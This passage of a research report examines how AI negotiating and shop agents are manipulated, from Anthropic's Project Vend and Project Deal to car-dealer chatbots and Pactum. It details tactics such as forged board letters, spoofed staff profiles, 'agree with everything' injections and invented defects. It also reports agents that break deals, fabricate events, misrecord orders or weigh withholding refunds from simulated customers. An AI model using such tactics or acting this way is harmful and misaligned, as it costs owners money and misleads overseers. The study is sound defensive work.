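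By writing more instructions, the owner can make some of these attacks count as violations of them. An agent told to keep its lowest price secret can apply that rule against Pungas's lost-notes trick. But no owner can forbid the agent to consider low offers or to believe any of what a buyer says, since it has to do both to bargain. Invented reviews, a very low opening price and a quick first proposal all work through ordinary parts of a negotiation, and a model could score 100% on an injection test and still be vulnerable to each of them.

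## Agents that traded real goods: Project Deal and Project Vend

In nearly all the experiments so far, nobody lost anything from a bad deal. However, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two projects in which language models bargained over goods that people actually received. In Project Deal, agents traded employees' belongings with one another. In Project Vend, an agent ran a small shop, and many of its customers tried to talk it into bad deals.

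### One market, run four times

For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should bargain. Everyone had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and no person could step in or approve a deal.

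Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only Run A's deals were real. Its agents made 186 of them, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners then met to swap the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

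Because the same goods were on sale in every run, the researchers could compare the prices different models got for the same item. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. The table gives the average effects of having Opus instead of Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

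| Measure | Effect of having Opus | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus sold, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus bought, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

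The average price was $20.05, so the last two effects are each about an eighth of that. They may be somewhat too large as estimates of haggling skill, because Opus agents could also have been better at finding good trading partners.

Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. This $5.55 gap is less reliable than the $2.45 from the comparison that accounts for differences between items. It is more than twice as large, and much of it probably comes from the two groups buying different things.

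Haiku appeared only in Runs B and C, and people exchanged no goods after those runs, so nobody lost money by being represented by it. The price differences reflect only what the agents conceded.

### Losses that owners did not notice

Before revealing which run was real, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four runs and asked them to rate each deal's fairness on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06 and those made by Opus averaged 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

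The owner of an agent under attack could be just as unaware. If the agent sells a lamp for $62, its owner sees a completed sale and has no reason to complain without knowing that ordinary buyers pay $80. A count of reported incidents would therefore miss most attacks of this kind. But a shop that sells the same lamp every week is more likely to notice than a one-time seller, because it can compare its prices over time.

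Anthropic also checked whether people gained by telling their agents to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Controlling for asking prices reduced the gain to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which was not significant either.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than those between models, because participants chose their own instructions and 69 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, they are slight evidence against the idea that one sentence telling a model to open low could achieve some of the trained Amazon buyer's success. At least one participant in Project Deal gave such an instruction, and aggressive buyers as a group did not pay less.

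### Parallel runs as a test of attacks

The market was not adversarial. The traders were colleagues, and one asked his agent to make sure people thought of him as nice, not as a haggler. Anthropic names prompt injection as a danger for future markets of this kind but did not test it in this one.

The parallel design would nevertheless suit a test of transfer. Researchers could tune an attacker on a simulated seller and then enter it in a market like this one. In the first run, an ordinary buyer's agent would bargain for the lamp. In the second, the attacker would take that buyer's place, and the difference in price between the two runs would be the effect of the attack. In the third, the attacker would face the same seller running on another model, and any drop in the effect would show how much the attack weakens when the model changes.

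Each item would have its own baseline from an ordinary buyer, which matters when the goods range from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Two identical runs, like A and D, would show how much prices vary by chance. Because owners state their minimum prices in the interviews, researchers could also count the sales below those minimums.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the smallest effect such a test could detect. A difference of $3.64 across 44 items with a *p*-value of 0.011 implies a standard error of about $1.40. An attack that lowered the average price by less than about $2.75 would have been hard to distinguish from chance, but a reduction as large as the $18 in the lamp example would have been obvious.

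Agents in one market also affect each other. A buyer that overpays for a bike has less left for a snowboard, so an attacker could change the outcome of deals it took no part in. Researchers could limit this by including only a few attackers in each run and doing more runs.

### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the same office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

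Employees talked the agent into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that an employee also got $200 from the shop by falsely telling its agent that it had previously committed to a discount. Pungas's similar false claims had failed in the MIT contest, where agents could check them against the conversation. The shop's history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent had to rely on notes and may have been unable to check the employee's claim. If so, a tactic that failed on simulated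 targets worked on a live system because the live system had been running for longer. However, the models also differed, and both accounts are anecdotes.

The agent refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave customers tungsten cubes for free. Its safety training apparently still worked, which fits the idea that a discount doesn't count as a safety violation. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant customers' requests.

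The shop also lost money for reasons other than persuasion. The agent priced metal cubes without checking what they cost, and it passed up a $100 offer for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. No comparable shop served only ordinary customers, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from customers who tricked the agent.

### A second agent as a check

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Its new instructions required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

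After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop money. Anthropic concludes that the chief executive may have hurt the business, and notes that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic gives more credit to the research tools and required procedures.

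The fall in discounts is hard to interpret because so much changed at once. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals and had moved on to other tricks. One persuaded both agents to agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. A 1958 US law forbids this, and the plan went ahead until a colleague told the agents it was illegal. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper agent accepted the claim and ended up announcing that an employee had become the real head of the business.

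Most of these checks still depended on a language model's judgement. A customer who could persuade the first agent might also persuade the second, but persuasion would not change a price floor set in ordinary code. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in either phase, so Project Vend doesn't show how a well-protected shop would have done.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

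Anthropic turned to journalists as its own staff lost interest in the shop. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) reports that the company lent a machine to Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at the *Wall Street Journal*, and her colleagues. The journalists tested the setups from both phases, so the later one probably ran on Sonnet 4.5.

Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that the agent in the trial started with $1,000 and at first turned down unreasonable requests. Then the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. One of them exchanged about 140 messages with the agent and persuaded it to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment. Another convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy, and prices went to zero again.

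The chief executive agent canceled the free promotion. A journalist then produced forged documents in which the company's board suspended the chief executive's authority and all profit-making sales. The chief executive resisted at first but gave in, and everything became free again. The agent had also ordered wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, which it had earlier refused to buy under any conditions. When the trial ended after three weeks, the business was about $1,000 in debt.

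By then the agent could place orders of up to $80 without human approval. A PlayStation 5 costs several times as much, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit failed. A spending limit would not have stopped the free snacks, because each one was a small loss.

If Sonnet 4.5 did run the later arrangement, its resistance to the fixed texts in *Magentic Marketplace* was again a poor predictor of how it would handle attackers who adapt. In the newsroom it was selling instead of buying, and it faced dozens of people who could keep trying, read its answers and build on one another's successes.

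### What the concessions cost

The office and newsroom shops together lost at most a few thousand dollars in the incidents with published sums. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives much larger figures. It covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had served more than 500 people and used six language models, and customers tried to fool each one several times a day.

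In one case, an agent on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" with everything at $1. A customer asked to buy credit to spend later, and the agent sold him $50,000 of it for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit itself. After a customer questioned whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and ended up cancelling the orders. Andon Labs describes the sale as a direct loss of $49,000, which is the size of the agent's concession. The realised loss must have been far smaller, because the agent cancelled the orders and could never have honoured the credit when all seven machines together had sold little more than $14,000 worth of goods.

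In another case, customers made a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee, and the agent agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each. It could not tell the profiles apart because the software showed it only the user's name. The company lost nothing because a person still had to make the final purchase. A simulation of a single conversation would have missed both this weakness, which lay in the software around the model, and the human step that prevented the loss.

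### Vending-Bench and the real shop

The shop grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which language models run a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock from suppliers by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies.

A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o estimates a normal price, a normal level of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. If a 10% higher price cuts sales by 20%, for example, the elasticity is −2. The software then adjusts sales for the season, the weather and the variety of goods, and adds random noise.

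The formula cannot represent a customer who asks for a discount, invents an earlier promise or forges a letter from the board, so the simulation could not have predicted the losses that customers caused by talking to the agent. Its results were also optimistic about the business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the simulation, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, whereas the newer Sonnet 3.7 lost money in the real shop.

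Other kinds of failure appeared in both the simulation and the office. In its shortest simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as though its orders had arrived when they hadn't, tried to close the business and, when the daily fee continued, wrote to the FBI to report a crime. In the office, Sonnet 3.7 invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A reader of the simulation's results could have expected a long-running agent to make occasional factual errors, but not to give away its stock.

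*Vending-Bench* is one of several tests that score simulated sellers mainly by the money they accumulate. *AutoVend* (2026) argues that such totals reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. An agent that customers cheated could finish with the same balance as one that forgot to restock.

Andon Labs has since changed the simulation based on its experience with real machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers among the additions, and Futurism reports that suppliers may try to exploit the agent and that trusted suppliers can go out of business. The simulated agent now faces hostile bargaining when it buys stock, whereas the real shop's worst trouble came from its customers.

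Recent models bargain ruthlessly in the simulation. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made a record profit of $11,182 in a July 2026 competition between three agents, while breaking 11 agreements with its rivals. It might still believe a customer who falsely claims that the board has abolished prices, because lying to a rival and spotting a customer's lie are different skills. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a simulation. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable model considering whether to withhold a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed.

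### Replaying a real incident

Nobody appears to have published a bargaining attack that was developed in *Vending-Bench* and then tried on a real shop. The nearest work starts with a real business, which Andon Labs now copies at a chosen moment, including the agent's accumulated history, and continues in simulation. The researchers can then send the same message to many copies and see how often the agent gives in. Petersson says agents in these copies seem much less aware of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

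His example comes from a radio station that an AI agent was running. A listener asked for a song strongly associated with Nazi marching, and the agent, which ran on a Gemini model, played it. Andon Labs repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. However, a model that never played the song in 25 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 11%.

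The same method could also test a bargaining attack, although this request was not one. Gemini also ran a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm, where a customer talked it into a 99% discount. Running copies of the café from just before that conversation would show how often Gemini agrees to the discount and whether other models do too. Petersson reports that GPT-5.5, which later took over the café, was much harder to manipulate, but it started after the publicity around the opening had died down and so faced different customers. It also refused to give free items to an influencer in exchange for promotion, a trade Petersson thought might have been worthwhile. A proper test would include reasonable requests, because an agent that refuses everything would also resist every attack.

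To test deployment transfer, researchers would still have to take an attack that worked on the copies and try it on the live café.

### Customers who came to play

The people who made these shops fail had been invited to try, or worked in places where many people tried for fun. Andon Labs accepts that this made the tests somewhat less realistic. Few shoppers would write 140 messages for a free snack, although a fraudster might for something valuable. The owners were also unusual, because they wanted to see failures and could treat the losses as research costs. But ordinary customers have also talked shop chatbots into bad offers, so the weakness isn't confined to these settings.

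The stakes were low in both projects. The median item in Project Deal sold for $12, and a company would probably put stronger checks on an agent that negotiated contracts worth thousands. Both projects also used only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic wrote the main reports on them. Andon Labs' machines used a wider range of models, and the company found all of its agents too eager to please. But the costly concessions it describes in detail came from Claude Sonnet 4.

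These agents have improved. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break a newer Andon Labs agent called Vendo. It rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, although forged documents had worked in the earlier newsroom case. The two cases differ somewhat, because the *Fortune* journalists were asking for things such as firearms and marijuana, which a model might refuse regardless of the letter. Vendo's main failure was in handling orders, which was unrelated to persuasion. It lost track of several orders, recorded some goods as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the event.

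The office and newsroom shops were production systems, and they show that ordinary persuasion can cause actual losses without any tuning. They do not measure whether attacks transfer from simulation, because customers worked out their tricks on the live agent. For a shop with an equally compliant agent, ordinary persuasion may be a greater worry than transferred attacks, since attackers would not need a simulation.

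## Shop and dealer chatbots that customers talked into bad offers

Anthropic's office customers were playing with a shop whose owner wanted to learn from its failures, but chatbots on companies' ordinary sales pages have also promised customers terms that nobody had approved. Several of these bots were only meant to answer questions, so their owners had probably never given them a reservation price or expected anyone to bargain with them.

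### A car for one dollar

In late 2023, Chris White, a Californian musician and software engineer, noticed that the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer, ran on ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he asked it to write a computer program, and it did. His screenshots spread, and other people began trying to make the bot act against the dealer's interests. Fast Company reports that one of them told it to agree with everything the customer said, then got it to commit to selling a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Futurism notes that the bot called this offer legally binding, but it wasn't, and there is no report that anyone got a car for $1. Fullpath, which supplied the bot, quickly shut it down on that dealer's site.

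The Decoder describes a less extreme case, in which a customer talked a Chevrolet chatbot into cutting the price of a Trax by about 7%, from $18,633 to $17,300 with extras included. This offer would be more useful to a buyer than the $1 Tahoe, because a salesperson might honour it.

The episode as a whole is well documented. White gave his own account, and Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, discussed the pranks with Business Insider, which also reviewed some of the bot's logs. The $1 exchange itself, however, is known mainly from a screenshot. When the car site The Autopian tested the chatbot about a day later, the bot refused questions unrelated to cars. The Autopian therefore considered the screenshots probably genuine but unproven in its article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Horwitz argued that they were rare exceptions among many failed attempts, but did not dismiss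 them as fakes.

### Viral claims that companies denied

Two chatbot stories from 2026 may have started with forged screenshots, which are easy to make. Posts that drew more than a million views claimed that McDonald's customer-service assistant would fix people's software for free. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the images were probably fraudulent. A nearly identical claim had circulated in March about Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot. Sally Evans, a Chipotle communications manager, said that someone had Photoshopped the post and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code.

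Chipotle's denial is stronger than McDonald's because Evans gave her name and made a specific technical claim that former staff or suppliers could contradict. The McDonald's denial comes from an unnamed source, and the company had reason to deny the story even if it were true.

Neither claim involved a bad deal. If true, they would have shown that customers could get a bot to leave its assigned subject and write software, as White did in Watsonville. That may be a useful first step for an attacker, but it doesn't show that the bot would offer food at a discount.

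### A discount code that the shop's software rejected

On 6 February 2026, the owner of a small British online shop asked for legal advice on Reddit. The shop's chatbot answered customers' questions from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., when the owner was away. It had worked well for more than six months, according to the Russian site Championat, until one customer talked to it for about an hour. The customer got it to show how good it was with percentages, moved on to discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed. The bot made up a discount code for 25% off and eventually raised the discount to 80%.

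The customer then placed an order of about £8,000, expecting to pay a fifth of that. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa's article for a Syracuse University law and technology journal, gives the fullest account of what followed. The shop's ordering software rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. According to dev.ua, the customer threatened to sue.

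The bot's concession was worth about £6,400, but the owner apparently lost only time. A filter for malicious instructions would have caught little of what the customer wrote, because compliments and questions about percentages are harmless on their own.

All of these details come from the owner's anonymous posts, which the news reports repeat. Neither the shop's name nor the conversation appears to be public. The owner was asking for legal advice, and so had little reason to invent the whole story but some reason to portray the customer as a schemer. The customer might say that they asked for a discount and received one.

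### Two offers that companies ended up paying

In June 2026, Zack Giacomelli faced an expensive repair to his 2021 BMW X3 and asked the dealer, BMW Toronto, whether it would buy the car back. He texted about the sale with "Quinn", not knowing it was a chatbot. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, which draws on a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, says that Quinn offered C$27,162.79. Giacomelli asked for C$28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in that afternoon. Moments later, a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer.

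*AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) ends its account there. The dealer later reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026). The magazine also reports that the dealer said Quinn had confused the amount Giacomelli still owed on his car loan with the price the dealer would pay. The mistake reportedly cost about C$7,000.

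Nobody alleges an attack here. Giacomelli made one counteroffer, as any seller might, and the dealer didn't pay the higher figure. The case is better documented than the British one because he gave his name and showed CBC the messages, and the dealer admitted the mistake.

In a similar case from Utah, Robert Brown wanted Choice Home Warranty to replace his failing air conditioner. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that he turned down an offer that would have cost him $1,800, then asked in the company's chat for the maximum payout of $3,000. The chatbot agreed and assured him several times that payment was under way. When no money came, he phoned the company, and an employee told him that the chatbot was about a week old and had been confusing customers. The company refused to pay, but sent him a check after KSL's reporter contacted it.

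Brown only rejected an opening offer and named his own figure. He believed his contract allowed a cash payout, so it's unclear how much of the $3,000 the company would have owed him anyway.

### When a company must honour what its bot says

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The bot replied that passengers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But its answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

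The tribunal did not treat the bot's answer as a contract. It found negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- The bot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada had been negligent in making it.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- This reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, which covered the C$650.88 difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees.

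The decision is a weak guide to other cases. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, says the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small-claims court. Air Canada also argued its case poorly. It claimed that its contract terms protected it but didn't submit them, and it offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Still, Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law and points to an older American case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

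Reasonable reliance would be the hardest requirement for an attacker to meet. Someone who has just told a bot to agree with everything can hardly claim to have relied on its agreement. The shop's software had also warned the British customer by refusing the code. Giacomelli had a much stronger case, since he thought he was texting a person and the offer was a believable price for his car.

Subtle attacks may be easier for a customer to defend in court than absurd ones. A customer who manipulates the lamp seller into accepting $62 can say that this seemed a normal price for a used lamp, unless the chat log shows the manipulation. The shop's price floor would not stop this sale.

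Hinojosa argues that courts should instead rely on apparent authority, under which a company is bound by a representative's promise if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe the representative could make it, whatever the representative's actual instructions were. She argues that an official chatbot on a company's site creates this belief and that a standard disclaimer should not let the company escape liability. Even under this test, a customer who spent an hour coaxing a help bot from a 25% discount to 80% might lose, because a reasonable customer might not believe the bot could make that offer.

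A later Chinese ruling reached the opposite result. In June 2025, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost. According to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that an AI system cannot act as its provider's agent and that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. She dates the judgment to January 2026, but Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) gives 29 December 2025.

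The two rulings conflict less than they appear to because their facts differ. The Chinese user was talking to a general-purpose chatbot about a university, while Moffatt was asking an airline's bot about the airline's own fares. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou court also relied on the fact that the developer had not authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf. A company that tells its bot to quote prices or arrange purchases would find it harder to argue that it gave no such authorisation.

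In all five cases, the bot conceded something, but only some of the companies paid.

| Case | What the bot conceded | What the company gave up | Did the customer try to trick the bot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Tahoe | A $76,000 car for $1 | Nothing | Yes |
| British online shop | About £6,400 off an order | Nothing except the owner's time | Yes, according to the owner |
| BMW Toronto | About C$7,000 too much for a used car | About C$7,000 | No |
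| Choice Home Warranty | A $3,000 payout | Up to $3,000 | No |
| Air Canada | A refund of C$650.88 | C$812.02, including interest and fees | No |

The customers who tried to trick a bot got nothing, and the others got their money. The others had also been promised more modest concessions, which were probably easier to honour. Publicity helped too, because both the BMW dealer and the warranty company refused to pay until a journalist asked about the case. Five cases that became news can't establish a general rule, but they show that a company's staff often decide whether to honour a chatbot's promise.

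### Attempts that nobody counted

These incidents can't show how often persuasion works, because the failed attempts are missing. In the Chevrolet case, Business Insider reports Horwitz's claim that people tried for hours and the bot mostly resisted, and the logs its reporter reviewed contained many refusals. Fullpath had been offering these chatbots for about six months, and Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers used them. Five bad offers would mean a success rate of 5% if there were 100 serious attempts, but 0.05% if there were 10,000. Fullpath's logs might have made it possible to calculate the rate, but Business Insider's report gives no count of attempts or successes.

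Successful attempts are missing too. People share a $1 car offer because it's funny, but someone who gets 7% off has good reason to keep the method private. The dealer may not notice either, just as the owners in Project Deal didn't. Companies can also settle complaints before anyone hears about them. If the McDonald's and Chipotle posts were fakes, some apparent successes never happened. Unreported failures make attacks look more effective than they are, while unreported successes make them look rarer, so even the direction of the error is unknown.

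*Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023), an early study, did count everyone who tried. It invited visitors at a public event in central Europe to buy an imaginary used car from GPT-3.5. Both the visitors and the model were told that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000, and the model opened at $45,000. It was instructed to maximise the price and negotiate hard, but also to agree on a fair price. Of the 41 recorded negotiations, about 60% ended in a deal.

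The average price was about $21,700. About a quarter of the buyers failed to get below $30,000, about 10% paid less than $10,000, and one got the car for free. The paper also mentions a conversation in which the model agreed to pay the buyer to take the car, but this apparently came from an earlier trial run.

That 10% is only about four people if it refers to all 41 negotiations, and two or three if it refers to those that ended in a deal. If it was four of 41, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%.

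Few of the successful methods required technical knowledge. Some buyers invented rust spots or torn seats, and the model reduced the price for each new defect. One buyer complained that the car had no airbag, then sent the same message again after the model came down to $3,000. The model then offered $2,000. Unlike the recycled sentences of 2019, a complaint about a missing airbag is a reason to lower the price whatever the goods are worth to the seller, so this kind of text might transfer more easily.

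One person used prompt injection to get the car for free. Their message replaced the model's instructions with a story in which giving the car away would save the world. A cruder attempt to make the model ignore its instructions ended the game. The same model gave $40,000 as its final price to one buyer who offered around $20,000, but accepted $4,400 from another who proposed a small deposit and monthly payments.

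The study's 10% can't be used as an estimate for real shops. The seller's instructions were not secret and gave a typical price range but no minimum, so selling at $9,000 did not break a rule. The model had no stock records to check invented defects against, and no owner stood to lose a car. The buyers were trying to get the lowest price they could, unlike most customers who ask a dealer about brake lights. GPT-3.5 is also long obsolete, and current models would probably be harder to fool with these methods.

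*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial on 100 live websites between May and September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors, mainly to a sales agent called Javo, an agent running on the general-purpose model GPT-5.2, or no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got human sales staff instead. Tannenbaum reports three unauthorised offers from the GPT-5.2 agent and none from Javo.

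These are production systems with real customers, so the result is more relevant to a shop than one from an imaginary car sale. But the visitors were ordinary shoppers, and nobody had asked them to attack the agents. Software also checked every price, discount and policy statement against the site's own data before the customer saw it, so a made-up 80% discount should not have got through. The low counts are therefore evidence that such a system rarely makes unauthorised offers in normal use, but they provide little evidence of how it would cope with a determined attacker. The difference in counts is also too small to show that Javo is safer. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo and is the preprint's only author, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

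### Tricks that customers pass on

Nobody in these incidents is known to have practised on a simulated target, so the incidents, like the vending-machine trials, can't show whether laboratory attacks work on production systems. They do offer a little evidence on whether a trick that works on one production system works on others. After the Tahoe story, *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reported that Motor1's own attempts had failed. These other chatbots may have had better instructions from the start, or their suppliers may have read the same news and fixed them. About a day after the story broke, the Watsonville bot was refusing unrelated questions. A trick that goes viral may therefore stop working before many people can copy it, but suppliers get no such warning of an attack that is kept private.

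Some shops use bots that are supposed to haggle, which gives customers more reason to copy each other's tactics. Nibble, founded in 2020, lets customers negotiate over individual products, and a reporter tried it on a light fixture for 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount*. Fortune (2024) quotes a shopper who expects people to start sharing guides to getting Nibble's best price. Such a guide could help even if the bot never goes below the shop's minimum, because many customers presumably stop bargaining before they reach it. Nibble or one of its shops could estimate how well a shared tactic works on a live negotiating bot by comparing the prices paid before and after a guide appeared.

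## Pactum's supplier negotiator and the checks around a production model

Pactum, which employs Pungas, sells businesses a system that negotiates with their suppliers' staff. Each business decides in advance which terms it would accept. Walmart is Pactum's best-known customer.

### Walmart's pilot

The main account of Walmart's experience is a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article by Remko Van Hoek, a professor of supply chain management, and three co-authors, two of whom worked for Walmart. *Chatbot Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, summarises it. Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of its deals with them were standard agreements that nobody had negotiated in detail. Hiring more people to negotiate them would have cost more than it gained.

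In early 2021, Walmart tried Pactum's chatbot in Canada for three months. The chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers of goods that stores use, such as shopping carts. Walmart wanted better payment terms, and in return the chatbot could offer concessions on the standard clause that let Walmart end a contract. It could also offer suppliers chances to grow their business with Walmart in exchange for lower prices.

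The chatbot closed deals with 64% of the suppliers in an average of 11 days, and Walmart saved an average of 1.5%. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that Walmart had aimed for agreement with only 20% and that payment terms lengthened to an average of 35 days.

Walmart then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. By late 2022, the chatbot had reportedly closed deals with 68% of suppliers and saved an average of 3%. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals* (2023) attributes these figures to Pactum and notes that Walmart did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Two Walmart employees helped write the main account, so nearly all the published results come from people with a stake in the project.

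These figures don't measure resistance to attack. A supplier that tricked the chatbot into generous terms would count among the 64%, and would probably also report being satisfied. Supplier satisfaction, which Pactum emphasizes, is therefore weak evidence too. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person, and Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) now gives 85%.

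The early results also came from a different kind of software. Pactum's algorithm turned scenarios from Walmart's buyers into negotiation scripts. Mary Lacity, one of Van Hoek's co-authors, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that nobody should compare the system with ChatGPT, because its results were predictable and it would not generate options that the buyer hadn't approved. Such a system would have given a prompt injection little to exploit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* now describes the Pactum products at Walmart as agents built on language models, so the results from 2021 and 2022 may be a poor guide to the current system. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that Walmart has used the agents to lengthen payment terms with thousands of suppliers, but its source is Pactum's website.

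### Wording for the model, arithmetic for the software

Pungas recommends leaving only the wording to the language model, while conventional software does the arithmetic and enforces the limits.

Pactum's *The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform* describes two parts of the company's system that serve this purpose. The Contract Space defines which terms are negotiable. The Value Function calculates what each term and trade-off is worth to the client, so that the system doesn't offer a deal that loses money.

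A simple version of such a function might work as follows. Suppose a retailer spends $100,000 a year with one supplier, so a 1% discount is worth $1,000. If the retailer borrows at 7.3% a year, paying one day later is worth $100,000 × 0.073 ÷ 365, or $20. A discount of *d* percent combined with *n* extra days to pay is then worth, in dollars a year,

1,000*d* + 20*n*

The supplier offers 30 extra days if the retailer accepts a 1% price rise. The extra days are worth $600 to the retailer and the price rise costs it $1,000, a net loss of $400, so the software rejects the offer however well the supplier argues. The language model only has to extract the two numbers from the supplier's message and write a polite refusal.

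If the supplier asks for a rise of 0.5% instead, the package is worth $100 and the software may accept it. But if the supplier would have given the 30 days without a price rise, the retailer has given away $500 a year, and a rule that only blocks losses can't detect it.

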